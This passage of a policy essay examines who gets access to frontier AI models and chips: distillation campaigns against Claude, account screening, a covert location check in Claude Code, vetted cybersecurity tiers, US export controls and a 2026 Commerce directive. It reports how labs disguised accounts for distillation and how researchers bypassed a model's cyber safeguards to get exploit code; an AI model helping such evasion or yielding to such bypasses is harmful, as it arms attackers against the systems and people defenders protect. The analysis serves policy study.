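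Other Chinese companies reportedly got access without inventing customers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* says that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions. These methods broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese regulation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence*. Many of these engineers may just have wanted a good coding tool.

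A personal subscription gives the developer a name and a payment card, neither of which reveals the user's employer. An ownership rule therefore works best on companies that buy in their own name and worry about breaking a contract. Mint's *Anthropic labels Claude Code 'high-risk software', bars employees from using it* reports that a person familiar with Alibaba's policies similarly told Reuters that individuals can disguise where they are, while large companies are more cautious about legal risk.

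Selling openly to a Chinese-owned firm has a security advantage, because the provider knows which accounts are the firm's and can suspend them all at once. A ban gives that up but makes access slower and riskier for the firm. The provider has to look for disguised accounts under either policy, since a firm with an open account could also run disguised ones. OpenAI's approach seems reasonable for everyday coding help, where a single answer does little damage, to the extent that its monitoring works. It is much less suitable for help with a cyberattack, which may be over before anyone reviews the account.

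### Finding the hostile accounts

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to only about 26 exchanges a day per account. A provider that examined each account separately might find nothing odd, so it has to find the connections between accounts.

In February Anthropic described how it had done this for the three earlier campaigns. Accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Technical data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full could look harmless by itself, but it looked much more suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

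The campaigns ranged from about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The laboratories often went through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes detection harder. A provider that closes a whole network will also cut off some people who had nothing to do with distillation, although they were using an unauthorised service.

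Outsiders can't fully check these allegations, because Anthropic holds the data. Anthropic also had an interest in the response, since its June letter asked Congress to help American laboratories share information about such campaigns, tighten access to chips and penalise the Chinese laboratories responsible. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use. None of this makes the evidence wrong, and three US agencies supported the general charge in a September warning, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation of the numbers and of how much the campaigns helped the Chinese laboratories.

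Even a good screen will mostly flag innocent people if hostile customers are rare. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile. Its screen catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- hostile accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- harmless accounts flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Although the screen classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly, only about 8% of the 10,890 accounts it flags are hostile. It also misses 100 hostile accounts.

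Whether 8% is enough to act on depends on the harm and on how the provider responds. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, with a harm of 50, a benefit of 1 and no substitutes, the provider should refuse anyone with more than about a 2% chance of being hostile, so closing all 10,890 accounts would be right. With a harm of 5, the threshold rises to about 17% and closing them would be wrong. The provider could also respond more mildly, by asking for identification or passing doubtful requests to a less capable model. This would still annoy nearly 10,000 harmless customers, but most could keep working.

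A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If the provider applied another screen with the same error rates to the flagged accounts, about 810 hostile accounts and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. The number of missed hostile accounts would rise from 100 to 190. But real checks usually share some errors. For example, if software mistakes a security researcher for an attacker, a human reviewer may do the same.

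Fewer false positives also help. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces one of the company's general-release models, says that newer cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer of them. The same improvement in the example would leave about 4,000 harmless accounts flagged and raise the hostile share of flags to 18%, if the screen still caught 900 hostile ones. But Anthropic achieved part of its reduction by changing its rules to let ordinary users look for software flaws, which its safeguards no longer need to stop.

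### The hidden check in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and execute commands, so users have to trust it more than they would a website. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used it to check whether customers were in China, without telling them.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the check applied to people who connected through a proxy, an intermediate server that can hide where traffic comes from. Claude Code compared the computer's time zone with two Chinese ones and searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It then encoded the result in tiny changes to the instructions sent to the model, such as a slightly different apostrophe in the line giving the date. Users could not see the difference, but Anthropic could read it.

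A Reddit user discovered the check about three months later and complained that the release notes had not mentioned it, that Anthropic had disguised the code, and that a skilled attacker could easily get round it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, described the check as an experiment to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the check in the next day's release.

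Alibaba reacted within days. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reported that the company had classed Claude Code as high-risk software in an internal notice and banned it at work from 10 July. Alibaba told staff to use its own coding platform, Qoder, instead. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the report. On 9 July Hale (2026), in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, reported that Chinese authorities had warned users to uninstall the tool.

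Anthropic had already prohibited Alibaba's staff from using Claude Code the previous September, before Alibaba banned it too. The discovery of the hidden check may have done more to keep staff from using the product than the check itself.

The check was a weak screen. It could miss staff of a Chinese-owned company who worked in Singapore on local time, and it could flag a traveller who had returned from Shanghai without resetting the clock. A weak signal can still be useful combined with others, and Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them would help people avoid detection. But it could have told users that Claude Code collected information about their location and proxy without listing the exact signals. Hiding the whole practice gave honest customers a reason to wonder what else the tool might be sending.

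### From a list of partners to access tiers

Developers now refuse access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, instead of waiting to see how a customer behaves. They make exceptions for customers they have vetted.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model at hacking, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, though checking and repairing them had become the slow part. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose partners because a break-in to their software would be catastrophic for others, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting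 the model.

That is a sensible way to choose the first 200 users, but it leaves out nearly everyone else who defends computer systems. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools.

OpenAI was quicker to let people apply. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified individuals' identities automatically and gave a few partner organisations more permissive models. It added more tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that users in the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. A maintainer of a small open-source project would have had little chance of joining Glasswing in its first months but could at least apply to OpenAI.

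Anthropic then released its strongest model in two versions in June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Shortly afterward, a US government order interrupted access to both. In later releases, the company describes them as one model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, the safeguards block the request or pass it to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had set these safeguards conservatively at launch, so they would also divert some legitimate security work.

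The split is a real example of the limited version discussed in the previous section. Ordinary users of Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software, but the safeguards still divert requests to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Medical and elementary biology questions trigger the biology safeguards 85% less often than they did at the launch of Fable 5, but professional life sciences researchers must still use a weaker model or be accepted into a separate verification programme.

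Since October, security professionals who need more than this have been able to apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets them out as follows:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
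| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

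For Red Team access, Anthropic also wants evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together. The applicant must explain what it can't do with Red Team access.

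Many of the requirements concern theft more than the applicant's intentions. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. At the higher tiers they must also run background checks, control the devices that staff use and restrict outgoing network connections. A thief with an honest security firm's password can do as much damage as a dishonest firm, so these checks are worthwhile. But applicants attest to many of the controls themselves, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

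Ownership and nationality matter here too. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to provide access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The ownership rule addresses the same concerns, but here the reviewer weighs them with other evidence instead of applying a 50% threshold. This makes decisions more specific to each applicant but less predictable.

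OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and offers two tiers above standard access. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red is for organisations that do advanced security testing, and a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval on top of Red. For the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue alone does not loosen the safeguards. Approved users must switch on the looser safeguards, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for customers.

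OpenAI says that to get Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The company also refuses applicants in some regions, so location can rule someone out of its more sensitive services even though OpenAI objects to deciding on nationality alone.

### What honest users give up

Screening requires honest customers to reveal a lot. Mythos models come with 30 days of data retention by default, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, and approval for Daybreak does not exempt customers from OpenAI's data retention. A security team's stored conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in its employer's systems, and an intruder who stole those conversations from the provider would know where to attack. But without any records, a provider would struggle to connect the accounts in a distillation campaign or to work out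 later how an attacker had used its model.

Anthropic's compromise is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn of 2026. Automated monitoring still runs, but the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and the customer carries out any human review by default. Until the system is available, some customers with existing exemptions can continue without retention. The arrangement should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, but it offers less protection if the whole organisation is hostile, because the organisation would be reviewing its own misconduct.

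People who are wrongly refused access may find it hard to get the mistake corrected. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. When the company found a technical fault in its verification process, it apologised, removed access from the individual accounts affected, and told their owners to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days with better evidence, but this is less useful to applicants who don't know what was missing. Providers have some reason to keep their checks secret, but the base-rate example suggests that a large share of the people they stop may be harmless, so it would be valuable to let people appeal to a human reviewer.

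The speed of screening also matters. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on commercial models hindered the company's security team. Responding to a break-in now falls under Anthropic's Defense tier, which has a two-day target for decisions. Although that is quick for a background check, it is slow for a team with an intruder in its systems, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

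The checks also favour some honest applicants over others. An established American testing firm will probably have the right certificates, while a capable newcomer may have none. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Excluding an entire region is harsher, because it blocks a hospital's security team as well as an intelligence service, whatever evidence the hospital provides. Regional exclusion is easier to justify where the provider cannot verify identities reliably or where a single misuse would be very damaging. It is much harder to justify for ordinary coding and office work.

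Commercial motives are harder to separate from security motives when developers grant selective access than when they sell ordinary access. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and described selective access as a way for the two companies to make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from attackers. A security vendor with a better model may find flaws that its competitors can't, so a developer's choice of which vendors to trust can also determine which ones win business.

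Anthropic competes in that market with Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. An outside vendor that wants to use the verified models in a product needs separate approval for each one, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That restriction has a good security reason, since Anthropic would not have vetted the vendor's customers. But the approval process also lets Anthropic decide which of its competitors may use the model behind its own product. Publishing how many vendors it refuses, and why, would help outsiders judge whether it treats vendors fairly.

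## How governments license chips and rented computing power

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. Unlike the provider of a hosted model, its officials have to decide before they see how a customer behaves. The customer is usually a foreign company that they know only through an American seller's application. They can rarely find out what a buyer intends, so they rely on things they can check, such as the power of the chip, the quantity, the location of the buyer's headquarters and the stated use.

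### Following an application

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to a Malaysian data centre. One of the data centre's customers, a Chinese online retailer, rents computing power there.

The seller first checks the chip. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin, so the controls cover the chip and any server containing it. The seller then checks the destination. Sales to some countries need a licence whoever the buyer is. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), there have been about 45 such countries since November 2026, when BIS added Malaysia and four others. If the data centre were in Japan, the destination alone would not trigger a licence requirement.

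A sale anywhere in the world also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This group contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. The Malaysian data centre does not need a licence under this rule if its owners are Malaysian.

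Finally, the seller has to consider who will use the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a sale to any foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. If the Chinese retailer rents 300 of the B200s, it has 10.8 million TPP, which is under the limit. If it rents 400, it has 14.4 million, and the sale would need a licence even if the data centre were in Japan.

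This last requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

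BIS can reasonably treat a data centre's silence as a warning, because an honest one can usually answer easily. But some honest operators may have promised their customers confidentiality, and a small operator may not know who ultimately owns a customer. These operators will find it harder to buy chips, although nobody has evidence against them.

BIS and other government agencies then review the application under one of three policies: the presumption of denial described earlier; a presumption of approval, which only serious doubts about the customer can overcome; or case-by-case review, which starts with no presumption either way. Most sales to the United Arab Emirates, for example, get a presumption of approval, and the Emirati companies on a pre-approved list don't need a licence.

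BIS would review the Malaysian sale case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how closely that country's government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Most of these factors concern the Malaysian government more than the data centre. An honest company in a country with weak controls could therefore have more trouble getting a licence than a less honest one in a country with strong controls.

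The checks on headquarters and ownership help governments judge how likely a customer is to be hostile, while the limit on quantity reduces the harm a hostile customer could do.

### How the rules grew

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, mainly on sales to China and Macau, together with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Officials could not tell which Chinese buyers would pass chips to the military, so they restricted chips based on their performance and destination.

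Companies quickly adapted to both tests. Nvidia designed versions of its chips with slower connections, which fell outside the 2022 limits. Some Chinese companies obtained restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). In October 2023 BIS lowered the performance limits and extended the licence requirements to countries including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also began to consider where a buyer's parent company was headquartered, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Dubai.

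BIS took the opposite approach in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let foreign data centres apply for advance approval. The aim was to "cultivate trusted ecosystems" for the use of advanced chips. This was closer to the developers' vetted tiers than to a country ban, because a data centre could qualify through its own conduct.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined these approaches worldwide, using the three tiers of countries described earlier. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Officials would have considered the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the recipient accepted. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

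The chip industry objected strongly. In its filed comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the controls applied to ordinary products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). Allied governments protested too. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying with most of it. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, when it also dropped the controls on model weights and the advance approvals for data centres.

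Because of the long gap, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Some of these chips were probably smuggled into China, but companies that could legally rent the same chips often had no need to smuggle them.

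### Selling some chips to China

In January 2026, BIS made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips outright, through the case-by-case review mentioned earlier. The policy (Federal Register, 2026) covers exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and sets a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 does not. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919.

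To get the more favourable review, an exporter must promise that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no blacklisted company will use them remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries, and describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give undisclosed users models trained on them without permission from BIS.

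Other conditions protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay any US order or take factory capacity needed for US customers. For any given chip, the total computing power an exporter sells to China may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States. A company that had sold a million H200s for US use could sell up to 500,000 to China.

This cap limits China's share, but the permitted quantity rises whenever Americans buy more chips, so it sets no fixed limit on what a hostile buyer could do. BIS justified the policy partly as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and a relative cap makes more sense for that purpose. President Trump also tied approval of H200 sales to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The fee raises money but provides no evidence of the buyer's intentions.

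The policy checks the chips more strictly than the buyer. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance, but no comparable outsider has to inspect the buyer. The exporter relies on the buyer for much of its information about remote users and customer checks, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification.

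Chinese companies commented on the proposed conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), which describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. The Commerce Department showed the conditions to Nvidia, which sent them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and both companies suggested edits. Teter then explained the two companies' position on a call with US agencies. The department said that agencies routinely discuss proposed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security.

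Consulting buyers makes sense because they know which conditions they can meet. But it also gave the companies whose intentions were in doubt a chance to weaken the test. It is not publicly known whether Commerce accepted any of their changes.

The committee also revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which is on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties. Reuters reported that a blacklisted Chinese university with close links to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s in October. This is only one case, but the certifications were meant to exclude such customers. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

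The January policy also treats the same company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS can review an Alibaba order for H200s case by case if they are for a data centre in Hangzhou, but it presumes denial if they are for Alibaba's own data centre in Singapore. Officials may find direct shipments to China easier to track than chips that move through third countries. But an American court or inspector would be much more likely to get into the data centre in Singapore than the one in Hangzhou.

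### Renting chips abroad

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the announcement's wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

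The limit of 12 million TPP allows different numbers of chips depending on the model. These figures follow from the TPP values in *BIS Buys a New Toaster*:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Case-by-case review for sale to China |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | No |

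To see what this allows, suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s for 30 days. Each can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of the peak. There are about 2.59 million seconds in 30 days, and the total is

750 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

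The 750 chips provide substantial computing power, but far too little to train one of the largest models quickly. They would need almost 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let customers buy each year without a licence. Sellers and data centres will therefore have to check many customers who are nowhere near building a leading model.

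BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. It could use them for separate experiments or to run many copies of a finished model. But if it connected the sites to train one large model, they would probably count as linked.

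A data centre may also need a licence if it rents chips to a company that does not itself count as Chinese but trains or supplies models for one that does. This could affect developers that sell model access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, if those developers run the models on enough chips in data centres outside the United States. The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia that it would have trouble renting in Malaysia.

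Chips that are already abroad can come under the rule when their use changes. If the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example had no Chinese customers at first but later rented 400 B200s to some, it would need permission itself, even if another company had imported the chips. Sellers have to warn buyers about this. Foreign data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves it unclear what happens to those that apply in time but have no decision by then.

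The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies to advanced chips whatever their use. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk describes the four Asian countries as hubs for chips that Chinese laboratories rent or that traders send on to China. The White House says Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, but Fedasiuk points to its growing supply of computing power and its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business.

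Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports each month what it shipped, how much, and to whom. An American cloud operator can therefore bring chips into Singapore without a licence, but it would still need one to provide more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba there. The exemption seems sensible because US officials have much more power over an American parent than over a local company, though it also favours American operators over local ones.

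BIS also made it harder for restricted companies to have their own chips made abroad. Foundries now need a licence to ship some advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, a status that depends partly on location. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that lack approval, because designers in Israel can't qualify as authorised. The location rule thus restricts designers whom few American officials would regard as likely enemies, along with companies that officials do suspect.

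Companies may challenge the legal basis for controlling rented compute. BIS used to say that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it that power, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed but which has not become law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's compute, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Operators that relied on the old advice have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is a good one.

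### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon tighten the rules further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee heads had agreed to include three export-control bills in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could lobby for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

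The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access might give the November rule a stronger legal basis. As introduced, the bill would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving some other sales, as the government already does with major arms exports. Congress could then stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

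Representative Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, argued that advanced chips needed stricter controls. The activist Laura Loomer said the bill would give Congress a veto over President Trump's policy, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a similar criticism. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president was determined to allow. Congress's main power would be to delay a sale and make officials defend it publicly.

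The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. US officials would first ask allies to restrict sales to China, then extend American controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to get permission.

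A former congressman argued against all three in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He voted for that change and now fears that customers will similarly start choosing AI systems without American chips. This is a serious objection to broad controls on friendly countries, but it is less persuasive against restricting Blackwell sales to China, which the administration has already been refusing.

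### Whether compute is a good proxy

All of these rules use computing power as a stand-in for danger. But some military systems need very little of it, as Gupta and Reddie's examples showed, so a limit of 757 H100s will not stop someone from training one.

The limit also does little to prevent the misuse of existing models. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fit on two servers with eight H100s each, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. If the model's weights were published, a customer with 750 H100s could run 46 copies, each answering many requests at once. That would be plenty for a criminal group that wanted help with hacking, and renting the chips would not require a licence even if the group did so through a Chinese company.

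On the other hand, officials can count compute. They can multiply the number of chips by each chip's performance in laboratory tests, and a company that wants a lot of compute has to deal with a fairly small number of chip designers, factories and data centres. Training the largest general-purpose models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so a limit on compute is a much better proxy for the ability to build them than for military danger in general. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, on rented chips in Thailand, controls on rented chips address a route that leading Chinese laboratories actually use.

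A fixed limit will also become less useful as training methods improve. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, 750 H100s could do in about 16 months three years from now what would take them almost 11 years today. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same ability from spreading, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

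Officials could instead look more closely at what customers do with the chips. The November rule does this for one use, the "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as in online shops and video apps. A data centre needs no licence under the rule's 12-million-TPP control if it provides compute to restricted companies only for such systems and the exporter reports this to BIS. The definition covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendation, and excludes any that generate new content.

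The exemption partly addresses the industry's old complaint that the rules ignored how customers use chips. Chinese retailers need many chips to recommend products to shoppers, which seems harmless, but the same chips can train a language model the following month. To enforce the exemption, officials would have to know what a retailer is running, which is much harder to establish than how many chips it rents.

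A compute limit is easier to justify when crossing it starts an investigation than when crossing it decides the outcome. BIS has promised case-by-case review for data centres above the limit, but it has not said what it will consider. A Chinese games studio and a Chinese weapons laboratory that each rented 800 H100s would both trigger the requirement. Reviewers could tell them apart only from evidence other than the chip count, such as each customer's owners, other contracts and previous work.

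## Who decides when a developer and its government disagree

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed twice about access to the company's models. In February Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two models it had just released. The government wanted more access than Anthropic did in the first dispute and less in the second. A general preference for caution therefore can't justify giving either the government or the company the last word in both cases.

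### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence to give either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

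The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. American customers also lost both models, which Lutnick had not ordered.

According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

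How serious this was depends on what the bypass unlocked. Fable's classifiers, the small AI systems that block risky requests, are designed to also block many that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A minor bypass lets through only requests within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful ability, and the most serious kind, a "universal jailbreak", unlocks a whole class of them.

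Anthropic put Amazon's discovery in the mildest category. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

If that is right, cutting off Fable kept very little from attackers, because they had plenty of substitutes. Such comparisons can mislead when the baseline keeps rising, but a small model from the previous year is a fairly demanding baseline. The comparison is weaker in that Anthropic used the examples in Amazon's report, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of the same technique. Anthropic says its testing found no such danger, but it was also preparing to go public and had a large financial stake in the answer.

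### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it require one company to get a licence for particular transactions without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

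The claim that someone could export a model by using it in Boston also depends on the "deemed export" rule, under which US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An American chip company that shows a controlled design to an Iranian engineer in Texas may need a licence, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lutnick treated the models as controlled technology and access to them as a release of it. On that reading, Anthropic needed a licence before a Canadian in Boston could send Fable a prompt.

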